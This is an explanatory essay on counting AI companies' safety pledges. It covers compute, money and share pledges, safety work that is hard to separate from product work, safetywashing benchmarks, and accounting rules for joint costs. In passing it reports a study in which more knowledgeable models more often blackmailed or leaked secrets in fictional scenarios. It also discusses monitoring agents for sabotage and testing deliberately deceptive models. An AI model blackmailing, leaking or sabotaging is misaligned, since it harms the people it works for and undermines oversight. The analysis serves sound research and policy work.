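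Those records would need a shared definition. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such measurements. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for a related purpose, limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition errs toward counting harmless work as capability work rather than missing capability work, which takes Anthropic's tie rule further. It also treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a limit on capability research because small projects can't use up much of the limit. A definition for safety pledges would need to treat small projects more carefully, because much safety research consists of them.

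### Pledges of money and shares

Money is easier to count than compute, but the largest pledges do not specify how much of the money is for safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to charitable causes in October 2025 without giving a time frame. In 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, a rate at which the $25 billion would take 25 years to grant. In the Associated Press story published as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, the second pledge "follows" the first and supports similar causes, so it is unclear whether the $1 billion is the first instalment of the $25 billion. If it is, the foundation has promised $25 billion in all, and adding the two pledges together counts $1 billion twice.

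The money is for life science and health research, and for reducing the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation has also appointed Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, as head of "AI resilience", which concerns new challenges from more capable AI. That could include researching how to control AI systems or helping hospitals withstand cyberattacks. WTOP gives no amount for safety, so none of the $26 billion, or $25 billion, can be counted as safety spending yet.

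Outsiders can tell whether the foundation's pledge adds anything, which is harder with a promise of compute. The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and announced another $40.5 million in December 2025, so if it pays out $1 billion in a year, nearly all of that will be new. Grants also have named recipients, who can confirm that the money arrived. But the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf cautioned that the nonprofit's tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far its activities serve its charitable mission, and a recipient's confirmation wouldn't show that either.

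Some of the money could also return to OpenAI. If a university received $10 million for safety research and spent $2 million of it on access to OpenAI's models, the foundation would report $10 million in grants and the company would report $2 million in sales. Both entries would be correct. But the chips that ran those models would have served both a paying customer and a safety project, and OpenAI could be tempted to count them in a safety total too.

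In October 2026, Anthropic said it would give 5 percent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, and that its board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose. Hindustan Times puts the company's value at its stock market listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At that value, the first 5 percent would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, eight to eleven times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year.

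But the value of a shareholding isn't spending, because the fund would have to sell shares or collect dividends before it could pay for anything, and the price may fall before then. Anthropic suggested that the fund could support donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and efforts to deal with AI's effects on work. The donations could go towards safety research, but the company has not promised any of the money to it.

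Anthropic also said that roughly 20 percent of its stock will go to public purposes. That figure combines the fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their own holdings, and a scheme that matches employees' donations. The total may be accurate, but much of it is personal wealth, and crediting the company with the full 20 percent and the founders with their gifts would count those gifts twice. The fund will build on an earlier $200 million commitment on job losses. If the fund ends up paying that $200 million, the two announcements will overlap in the same way as the OpenAI Foundation's might.

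Spending on co-funded programmes is also hard to count when sponsors give compute instead of money. One example is the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Suppose a cloud company gives such a programme credits that have a list price of $5 million but cost the company $2 million to provide. The company and the programme may both report the $5 million, as in the earlier example of cloud credits. Counting it only once would still overstate the company's $2 million cost. If the researchers have used only half of the credits when the programme ends, the company's cost will be just $1 million.

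## Why is safety work hard to separate from product work?

A company can triple its reported safety spending by reclassifying its monitoring, and many other activities could also be counted as either safety or product work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered whether each kind of work could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its AI systems more useful. They note that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research.

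The largest group, 39 percent of the papers, was about human feedback, which has obvious commercial uses. Companies may also keep research secret if it would help their competitors. Work that reduces risk and also improves or protects a product may therefore be more common inside these companies than in their papers.

### Eight kinds of work

Training on human preferences is the clearest case of overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It makes offensive answers rarer, but it also makes a model more helpful, and an unhelpful chatbot would be hard to sell. A company with no interest in safety would still pay for nearly all of this training. The exceptions are methods for supervising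 future models whose work people can't check, such as debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge.

Refusal training reduces misuse by teaching a model to decline dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. It also protects the company from lawsuits. Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But refusals can also drive customers away, especially when the requests are harmless. A company interested only in profit would therefore do some refusal training, until more of it would cost more in lost sales than it saved by preventing lawsuits and scandals.

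Misuse classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes to stop people using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Classifiers have commercial value because they allow a company to sell a more capable model than it would otherwise release. A company would probably pay for filters against fraud on its own platform anyway. Profit is a weaker reason to screen for biological weapons, because an attack is unlikely in any one year and most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

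Monitoring AI agents reduces the risk that they delete data, break into another organisation's systems or sabotage research. Businesses are unlikely to give an agent access to their accounts if nobody would notice it going wrong, so customers have a reason to pay for monitoring. Developers also need to protect their own code from the agents they use. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling AI systems that might not share their developers' aims. Two years later, OpenAI accepts an overhead of about 20 percent on the inference it monitors. As companies hand more of their business to agents, profit may explain more of the spending on monitoring, so whether an activity counts as safety or product work can change over time.

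Pre-release testing checks whether a model has dangerous skills or behaves badly. A test reduces risk only if the company acts on the result, for example by adding a safeguard or delaying the release. Any software company tests its products for faults, and a company that sells a model to security professionals will want to know how well the model hacks. A test is much harder to justify commercially if its result could only delay a release and not help improve the product.

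Security work protects a trained model from thieves, who could copy it and run it without safeguards. The model is also one of the company's most valuable assets, so most of this spending would happen anyway. Still, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing. Such a delay could protect the public, the investment or both. Delaney and colleagues classify measures against theft as technical governance, outside their definition of safe AI development.

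Interpretability research, which made up 24 percent of the papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted, could reveal goals or plans that don't show in a model's answers. It can also help engineers find faults, and some jurisdictions are considering rules that would require companies to explain important decisions made by AI. A company seeking only profit might fund some interpretability research as a long-term bet, though probably less than it would with a safety motive.

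Some alignment research resembles preference training and helps sell products. Other alignment research has little commercial use, such as building deliberately deceptive small models to test whether safety methods can correct them. Delaney and colleagues found one paper of that kind. They did not expect companies' incentives to grow much for such work, for research on interactions among AI systems, or for research on systems that are safe by design.

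### Three tests of what counts

Under a purpose test, work counts as safety if the company did it to reduce risk. A checker can apply this test before there are results by reading project plans, but the company writes those plans, and people often have more than one motive. Anthropic states in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company could cite a duty like that to claim a safety purpose for almost anything it does.

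Outsiders often rely on labels to decide what counts as safety work. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of safety benchmarks by Ren, Basart and colleagues, describes "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates companies' safety output by having an AI model classify each of their publications as safety or capability work based on its title. This method sorts many publications with little effort, but a title like "Better feedback for language models" could fit either category.

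Under an effect test, work counts if it makes AI systems safer. A lenient checker would accept any improvement, while a strict one would require the work to improve safety more than it improves capability. Under either version, an honest experiment that fails counts for nothing. The strict version also requires an estimate of how much safety research helps capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* models a rule that reserves 25 percent of a company's compute for safety research, and assumes that this research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability directly. That implies a spillover of one fifth, which nobody has measured.

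Under a profit test, work counts only if the company would not do it for profit alone. Additionality is similar, but it requires that the company would not do the work without the pledge. A company whose founders care about safety might fund unprofitable alignment research without a pledge. That research would pass the profit test, but a later pledge that covered only that research would add nothing.

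The profit test also needs a time limit. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If preventing an industry-wide disaster counts as seeking profit, almost all safety work fails the test. A checker could avoid this by asking whether the work would pay for itself within, say, three years.

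In a hypothetical example of preference training, a safety team uses 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model to admit when it doesn't know something. The share of answers that the model makes up falls from 8 percent to 4 percent, and the model also gets better at coding and mathematics. The product team says it would have paid for 900 of the hours itself, because customers had complained about made-up answers. The other 100 hours covered questions that customers rarely ask.

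| Test | GPU-hours that count as safety | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1,000 | The safety team planned the work to reduce false answers |
| Effect, lenient | 1,000 | The model became more honest about what it knows |
| Effect, strict | 0 | The checker judges that capability rose at least as much as safety |
| Profit | 100 | The company would have paid for the other 900 anyway |

Each result is defensible. The strict effect test requires the most judgement, because no common scale exists for comparing a reduction in invented answers with an improvement in mathematics.

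The next table applies the tests to all eight activities. The entries are rough judgements about a typical company, and a particular project could differ.

| Activity | Usual purpose | Effect | Would profit alone pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Mixed | Safer and more capable models | Nearly all of it |
| Refusal training | Mostly safety | Less misuse, and some harmless requests refused | In part |
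| Misuse classifiers | Mostly safety | Less misuse, and earlier release of stronger models | In part |
| Monitoring of agents | Mixed | Safer if staff act on the alerts | Much of it, and probably more as agents spread |
| Pre-release testing | Mixed | Safer only if the results change a decision | Tests of quality, but fewer tests of danger |
| Security | Mostly commercial | Less risk of theft and misuse | Most of it |
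| Interpretability | Mostly safety | Uncertain | Some of it |
| Alignment of future models | Safety | Hard to show before such models exist | Little of it |

Research on aligning future models is the easiest safety work to distinguish from product work by its purpose and profitability, but its effect on safety is among the hardest to show. Security is nearly the opposite, since a company might do it entirely to protect its own property and still make the public safer.

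### Do safety scores follow capability?

To apply the effect test, a checker needs a way to measure safety. Developers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In 2024, Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

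They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
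|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get around refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
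| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. It might also be tempted to count the cost of the training run towards a safety pledge. Ren and colleagues also warn that a rise in some safety scores does not mean that overall risk has fallen, because the growth in capability that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge about weapons.

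The study is limited as evidence about spending. A correlation across many models doesn't show what a particular project did to one model. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its stated confidence matches its results, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. But when researchers compare techniques on a single model, the same score may pick out real improvements in stated confidence. The study also left out transparency and anomaly detection because they lacked established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about interpretability or monitoring. The models it tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old.

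*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from two years later, supports part of the finding and complicates the rest. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The overall findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

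Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A question might say only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model prejudiced about women might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. They found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

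Desai and colleagues found that refusal was an exception to the apparent link between safety and capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply followed general ability. This fits the commercial tension in refusal training, where more caution can make a product less useful. But they also found that benchmarks with the same scoring method were often more alike than benchmarks on the same subject, so some of the apparent links between safety and capability may come from how researchers score the answers.

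Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same problem within a single benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the researchers instead scored models on the share of safe records they labelled safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

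Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (the two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64), but this relation disappeared with 18 models. In a separate, exploratory test of 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to blackmail or leak secrets more often in fictional scenarios, but they also did better at ordinary customer-service tasks.

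Other work from 2026 gives reason to doubt both that safety always improves with scale and that it never does. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability far more than general gains in capability would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a newer model can be better at every task and still be more dangerous, because the knowledge that makes it a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm.

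Better safety scores from one model to the next are weak evidence that a company did the safety work it pledged to fund. A more convincing comparison would score the same model with and without a safety measure, on both safety and capability. This would test refusal training or a classifier fairly well, but it would be less useful for security work, which is meant to prevent theft.

### Should dual-purpose work count?

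Some people would count only safety work that is separate from product work, because they think a pledge should change what a company does. A company already has reasons to make its chatbot polite and to protect its models from theft, so a promise to do these things changes little. Ren and colleagues record the objection that "alignment" in practice often means "business alignment", training a model to do tasks such as writing code and summarising documents the way customers like. On this view, if such work counts, a company can meet its pledge through ordinary product development.

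Counting dual-purpose work as safety work also affects which projects a company chooses. Suppose a company promises 10 of its 100 units of compute to safety, and uses 6 for dual-purpose work and 4 for alignment research with no product use. It can move those 4 units to dual-purpose work and still report 10 percent, even though the share going to research with no product use has fallen from 4 percent to zero. The total could also mislead outside funders. Delaney and colleagues wanted to identify research that companies are unlikely to do, so that governments and charities could support it. A large safety total might persuade those funders that companies are already doing it.

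Defenders of dual-purpose work reply that a company would rarely do all of it without a pledge. It might train its model to refuse only the requests most likely to cause a scandal. It might monitor its agents well enough to satisfy customers but miss rarer signs of danger. A pledge could increase the work done beyond that point, but a strict rule would exclude this extra work along with the rest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* finds that targeted training does more for safety than capability gains alone would predict, which suggests that the extra work has real effects.

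Companies that make safety pledges can argue that work with commercial uses should still count. A new way to stop a model from helping with a weapon protects nobody until a company builds it into a model that people use. Brakes are safety equipment even though no one would buy a car without them. A rule that excluded all commercially useful work would also penalize companies for succeeding, because a safety technique would stop counting once customers wanted it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, would have dropped out of the safety total around the time it became useful enough to put in products.

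Counting a project as safety work only if it has no product value could push researchers away from the systems they most need to study. The easiest way to prove that a project has no product value is to keep it away from the product. A company might therefore move its safety team to older models and separate computers, where it could learn less about the systems most likely to be dangerous. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish their safety work so that regulators need not classify it. It acknowledges a similar danger, that companies might keep their newest code and methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant.

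Supporters of strict counting answer that a counting rule doesn't have to determine where researchers work. Researchers can study the newest model alongside the people building it, while the company counts only the experiments it would not have run for the product. If RLHF stops counting once customers will pay for it, it no longer needs pledged money, and the company can spend that money on safety work customers won't pay for. Product safety work also tends to address harms that customers notice, and gives less protection to outsiders or against dangers from future models.

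The strict side has the better argument about incentives, since a company that can count any useful safety work has little reason to fund work that earns it nothing. But strict counting relies on the profit test, which outsiders would find as hard to check as additionality. To count the extra 100 GPU-hours in the preference-training example, a company would need evidence that it would have bought the other 900 anyway, preferably from a product budget written before the safety team asked for the run.

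## How do accountants divide a cost that serves two purposes?

Companies rarely have clear evidence of what they would have bought for their products alone, so they need another way to divide the cost of dual-purpose work. Charities, universities and government contractors also have to divide costs when one letter, laboratory or fire crew serves two purposes, and the United States has detailed rules for how they do it.

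### Direct, indirect and joint costs

A direct cost serves one purpose, like the salary of a researcher who works only on alignment, while an indirect cost serves several, like the wages of guards who protect every chip in a data centre. The US government's *Cost Accounting Standards*, rules for companies that sell to it, define both terms using a "final cost objective", meaning a contract, product or other piece of work to which a company finally assigns costs. The company gathers its indirect costs in a pool and charges each piece of work a share.

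Suppose a company spends 100 units, of which 80 are direct costs and 20 are in the pool. The safety team's direct costs are 6 units, or 7.5 percent of the 80. If the company divides the pool in the same proportion, it assigns another 1.5 units to safety, whose full cost is then 7.5 units. If it reported 6 out of 100, it would leave out safety's share of the cost of guards and cooling.

Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014) gives the example of a letter that both advances a charity's mission and asks for money. The postage is a joint cost, but the wages of the person who writes the mission part are a direct cost of the mission. The charity must subtract all such direct costs before dividing the rest. An AI company could do the same with its monitoring costs. The pay of analysts who investigate only attempts to make weapons is a direct safety cost, while the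 compute that scans every conversation for all kinds of trouble is a joint cost.

### Four ways to split a monitoring bill

A hypothetical company spends 40 units a year on a system that monitors its AI agents for signs of sabotaging research or breaking into other computers, and for ordinary faults that would annoy customers. A system for safety alone would cost 30 units, and one for the product alone would cost 25. Two separate systems would cost 55, so the company saves 15 by building one.

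| Method | Charge to safety | Charge to product | Total booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Stand-alone cost | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| In proportion to stand-alone costs | 21.8 | 18.2 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 |

A purpose's incremental cost is what it adds to the cost of serving the other purpose alone. Adding safety to a product-only system raises the cost from 25 to 40, so safety's increment is 15. This quantifies the profit test, because the company would have spent the other 25 for its customers anyway. But if the company charges each purpose only its increment, it books 15 for safety and 10 for the product, leaving 15 of the 40 unassigned. It has to choose a main purpose and assign the remainder to it. If the product is the main purpose, the split is 25 for the product and 15 for safety.

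Under the stand-alone method, the company charges safety the 30 units that a safety-only system would have cost. One argument for this is that the public gets protection that would cost 30 units to buy separately. But the same argument supports charging the product the 25 units that a product-only system would have cost, and if the company charges both, it records 55 units of spending on a system that cost 40. The extra 15 units are the saving from building one system instead of two, reported as spending. A reader who sees only the safety report can't detect this, because 30 units is a plausible figure.

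The company can avoid this by using the stand-alone costs only as weights. Safety's stand-alone cost of 30 is 54.5 percent of the total of 55, so its share of the actual 40 is about 21.8. The *Journal of Accountancy* article calls this the stand-alone method, so a company that says it used "the stand-alone method" might mean either 21.8 or 30.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, assigns each purpose its average added cost over all the orders in which the company might have added the purposes. If the company had built for safety first, safety would cost 30 and the product would add 10. If it had built for the product first, the product would cost 25 and safety would add 15. Safety's average is (30 + 15) / 2, or 22.5, and the product's is (25 + 10) / 2, or 17.5. With two purposes, this splits the saving of 15 equally. With three, there are six orders to average,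 and the company needs a cost for each of seven combinations of purposes, only one of which it has built.

All four methods use estimated costs for systems that nobody built, so a company that wants a larger safety figure can skew the estimates. The next table shows the cost charged to safety if the company gets one estimate wrong by 10 units.

| Method | Honest estimates | Product-only cost given as 15, not 25 | Safety-only cost given as 40, not 30 |
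|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Stand-alone cost | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| In proportion | 21.8 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Shapley value | 22.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Calculating safety's incremental cost requires only one of the two estimates, the cost of a product-only system, which is usually the easier one to check. A checker may find an old product budget or ask what other firms charge for software that catches ordinary faults. The cost of a safety-only system is harder to compare with market prices because few people sell a system that looks only for sabotage by AI.

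Incremental cost also gives the most sensible answer when the company would have paid for the whole system for its product anyway. Suppose a product-only system would itself cost 40 and would catch sabotage as a by-product. Safety's incremental cost is then zero. The Shapley value still assigns 15 units to safety, and the proportional method assigns 17.1, although the company has spent nothing extra on safety. Those two methods divide a cost fairly between purposes, but the share they assign to safety is not evidence that a pledge changed anything.

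Accountants also use simpler measures. *Journal of Accountancy* mentions physical units, such as the number of lines in a letter devoted to each purpose, and the direct costs that each purpose has already incurred. A company could count alerts instead. If 30 percent of the monitoring system's alerts concerned sabotage or break-ins, safety would get 30 percent of 40, or 12 units. That is less than the 15 units that safety adds to the bill, which suggests that alerts are a poor measure here. An alert about sabotage may take far more computing to produce than one about a broken link. According to the article, any of these methods can produce an unreasonable result in some circumstances.

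### Federal grants and shared projects

Universities and other organisations that receive US federal grants often run several funded projects in one building with the same staff. *Cost Principles*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires them to divide a shared cost according to the benefit each project receives, if they can work out the proportions "without undue effort or cost" (title 2, section 200.405). If the work is too intertwined for that, they may use "any reasonable documented basis".

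Under this rule, a safety pledge would need a written method and the figures behind it. The company with the 40-unit system could probably defend allocating either 21.8 or 22.5 to safety. It could not charge 30 to safety and 25 to the product, because the total of 55 would exceed the system's cost. But the rule doesn't name a formula, so another company with an identical system might argue for 15. The documentation would show readers why the two companies' figures differ, but the figures still wouldn't be comparable.

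Section 200.403 bars a recipient from charging a cost to one federal award if it has already used the same cost in another federally financed programme, or to meet its required contribution to one. The ban covers earlier periods as well as the current one. Under such a rule, the company that promised 10,000 GPU-hours of safety testing to a government and another 10,000 to a charity would have to run 20,000 in total.

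The grant rules also don't let a recipient move a cost from the award it belongs to onto another to cover a shortage of funds. Under the same rule, a company that was behind on its safety pledge in December couldn't catch up by moving product bills into the safety account. But a recipient may shift costs that qualify under two or more awards if the law and the terms of the awards permit it. That exception would cause problems for a safety pledge, because dual-purpose work qualifies as both safety and commercial spending.

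The rule for equipment would also need to change. If an award specifically authorises the purchase of a machine, the recipient can charge the machine's cost to that award, even if it uses the machine for something else once the original project no longer needs it. This is harmless for a laboratory instrument that ends up in a teaching room. But if a company bought 1,000 chips for safety research, used them for six months and then moved them to customer inference, it could claim their whole price as safety spending. Counting GPU-hours as the company uses them would avoid this.

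The White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed amending these rules in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that Congress has barred the office from finalizing the changes through December 11, 2026.

### Staff time

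Some safety work depends more on people than on chips, so a pledge may need records of how staff spend their time. eCFR's *Compensation—personal services* (section 200.430) sets the standard for salaries that a recipient charges to a federal grant. The records must reflect the work people actually did and cover everything the employer pays them to do, including work unrelated to the grant. The total for each person may not exceed 100 percent.

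The last two requirements work together. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year spends half her time on alignment, 30 percent on the product and 20 percent on the monitoring system that serves both. If both teams count the monitoring work, the safety team reports 70 percent of her time and the product team reports 50 percent. Each report looks reasonable by itself, but a single record of her whole year would show a total of 120 percent, and somebody would have to correct it.

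The record doesn't show how to divide the 20 percent of her time spent on monitoring. If the company uses the Shapley value, safety accounts for 22.5 of the system's 40 units, so it gets 56.25 percent of that time. Her total safety share is then 61.25 percent, or $245,000, and the remaining $155,000 goes to the product. If the company uses incremental cost instead, her total safety share is 57.5 percent, or $230,000.

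A budget estimate made before the work is not enough to support a charge. A recipient can use estimates provisionally, but it must review them afterwards and correct the final amount. This matters for AI companies because their plans change quickly. A team that expects to spend 40 percent of its year on safety may end up spending the spring repairing a product launch. The rule lets a recipient ignore changes that last a month or two if the division is reasonable over a longer period.

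The regulation sets an easier standard for universities, requiring no precise assessment from them because teaching, research, service and administration are "often inextricably intermingled". AI companies that place safety researchers beside model builders could ask for the same leniency, and would have some grounds. But a company that has made a safety pledge gains from every hour of commercial work it counts as safety work, while a university has little reason to pass off teaching as research to meet a public promise.

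The burden on staff need not be large. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, requires time-and-effort reports only from employees who work on federally funded projects, according to its *Information for Prospective New Awardees*. State and local governments may, with approval, use random moment sampling, in which they record what employees are doing at randomly chosen times. The sample must usually cover the whole period and include every employee whose pay it will be used to divide, so a one-week snapshot like Anthropic's in July would not qualify.

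### Charging the same kind of cost twice

Cost Accounting Standard 402 applies to companies that hold certain government contracts. Its stated purpose is to prevent double counting by ensuring that a contractor charges each type of cost "only once and on only one basis". Double counting most often occurs when a contractor charges an item directly to a contract but leaves similar items in the indirect pool, so the same contract is charged for them again through its share of overheads.

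*Cost Accounting Standards* illustrates the standard with a factory that has ten firefighters for general protection. A new contract involves highly inflammable materials and needs three more at a fixed post. If the contract makes up 20 percent of the factory's work (a figure added here for illustration), the contractor may charge it for the three fixed-post firefighters and two of the ten general ones, five in total, but only if it has told the government in advance that it treats the two groups as serving different purposes.

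If the contractor charges the three firefighters directly and also leaves them in the pool, the contract pays for those three plus a fifth of the 13 in the pool, or 5.6 firefighters. Across all its contracts, the factory books 16 firefighters but employs 13.

An AI company could make the same mistake with monitoring. It might charge the safety team directly for extra monitors on an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model, and put the cost of general monitoring for all agents in a pool that every team pays into. If the cost of the extra monitors is also in the pool, the safety total counts part of it twice, because the safety team pays a share of the pool too.

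The standard also makes it harder to reclassify a cost unnoticed. A contractor that has always treated travel as overhead can't start charging one contract directly for its travel unless it removes similar travel from the overhead pool and amends its Disclosure Statement, where it reports to the government how it classifies costs. Under a similar rule, a company could still triple its safety total by reclassifying its monitoring, but it would have to treat all similar monitoring the same way, remove the cost from its product total, and amend a document that others can read.

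The usual way of dividing a pool of costs is sometimes unfair to one project. The standard's example is a contract that needs an unusual amount of planning. The contractor may divide planning costs by the number of planning documents instead of by hours of labour, provided it does so for every contract. The same issue could arise with the engineers who schedule jobs on a cluster. If those engineers cost 10 units, and the safety team uses 5 percent of the GPU-hours but submits 20 percent of the jobs, its charge is 0.5 units by GPU-hours or 2 units by jobs. The company could choose either measure, but it would have to use the same one for the product team.

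The contractor's Disclosure Statement largely determines whether two costs serve the same purpose. Standard 402 therefore requires a company to follow its own definitions but does not ensure that they are good. A company that declared in advance that all preference training was safety work would satisfy the standard.

The standard is still in force, although the board that issues it repealed several others in 2026. Redstone GCI's *Cost Accounting Standards Board (CASB) Makes Progress on Conforming CAS to GAAP* reports that contractors must still disclose their practices and follow them consistently.

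### Charities and the all-or-nothing test

Charities, like AI companies with a safety pledge, are tempted to relabel spending. Donors, journalists and rating agencies look at the percentage of spending that goes to a charity's mission, so a charity looks better if it reports a fundraising letter as education. Accounting Standards Codification 958-720, part of the US accounting standards for private organisations, sets three criteria for activities that combine fundraising with something else.

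*Journal of Accountancy* explains the three tests for dividing the cost of a charity activity that combines fundraising with other work. The activity's purpose must include the charity's mission or its management, and mission work should call on people to take a specific action. The charity must choose its audience for a reason other than their likelihood of giving. The content must support the mission. The charity divides the joint cost if the activity passes all three tests; otherwise, the entire cost counts as fundraising. Thomson Reuters' *Fund-Raising Costs Worksheet* also treats all costs of a joint activity as fundraising unless the activity meets the criteria.

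In one official example, a charity writes to the parents of all junior high school students, explains how to detect drug abuse, urges them to counsel their children, and asks for a contribution. It may divide the cost between its mission and fundraising. If it instead sends the same letter to parents chosen from a list of past donors, it must charge everything to fundraising, even costs that would have counted as mission spending in another activity. Suppose the postage is $60,000, writing the drug advice costs $20,000, and writing the appeal costs $20,000. If the charity splits the postage equally, it can count $50,000 as mission spending when it writes to all parents, but nothing when it writes to past donors.

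For a safety pledge, the whole cost of a dual-purpose project would count as commercial unless the project passed similar tests. Two tests from the purpose criterion would carry over well. A charity's activity fails if most of anyone's pay or fees for their part in it depends on the contributions raised, so a company's project might fail if most of a team's pay depended on sales. A charity can also show a genuine purpose by running a similar programme, on a similar or greater scale, without asking for money. An AI company could point to similar monitoring of internal models that no customer uses.

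The audience criterion might become a test of where the company puts its protection. Monitoring would pass if it covered the most dangerous models, but not if it covered only the customers who pay most. To meet the content criterion, a company might have to show that its staff act on the alerts, much as a charity has to call for action and not just inform people about a cause.

The 40-unit monitoring system would count as about 21.8 units of safety spending if it passed and zero if it failed. Zero is too low for a system that does protect the public, and a company that just missed one criterion would have reason to complain. But the strict cutoff means a company has to design a project so that its safety purpose is evident, whereas a sliding scale lets it claim a little credit for adding a little safety to a product project.

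Journal of Accountancy reports that, when accountants drew up the 1998 version of the charity rule, many commentators thought it would overstate fundraising costs, while others thought it was too permissive and would understate them. The finished rule requires charities that divide joint costs to disclose the kinds of activity involved, the total they divided and the amount they assigned to each category. AI companies could easily adopt the same requirement. A company that reported 100 units of safety spending, and added that 70 of them were joint costs assigned to safety, would tell readers much more than one that reported only the total.

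### Software with two functions

The US research tax credit lowers a company's tax bill when it spends money on qualifying research. Software that a company develops for its own administration, such as payroll, must pass a stricter test than software that outsiders use. Software that serves both the company's administration and outsiders is "dual function software" under section 1.41-4 of the tax regulations (eCFR, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*).

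The tax regulation presumes that such software is mainly for internal use. The company can rebut this for any part that serves only outsiders, and the cost of that part can count in full. The company may count a flat 25 percent of the remaining cost if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use. It has to estimate their use by an objective method, and the regulation accepts processing time. For a safety pledge, safety would replace use by outsiders, and the product would replace administration. The table applies the regulation's examples to the monitoring system.

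| Situation | Countable part of $50,000 in the official examples | Countable part of the 40-unit monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cost is for parts that serve only the favoured use, which is also 15% of the use of the rest | $31,250 | 25 units |
| No separable part; favoured use is 15% of the total | $12,500 | 10 units |
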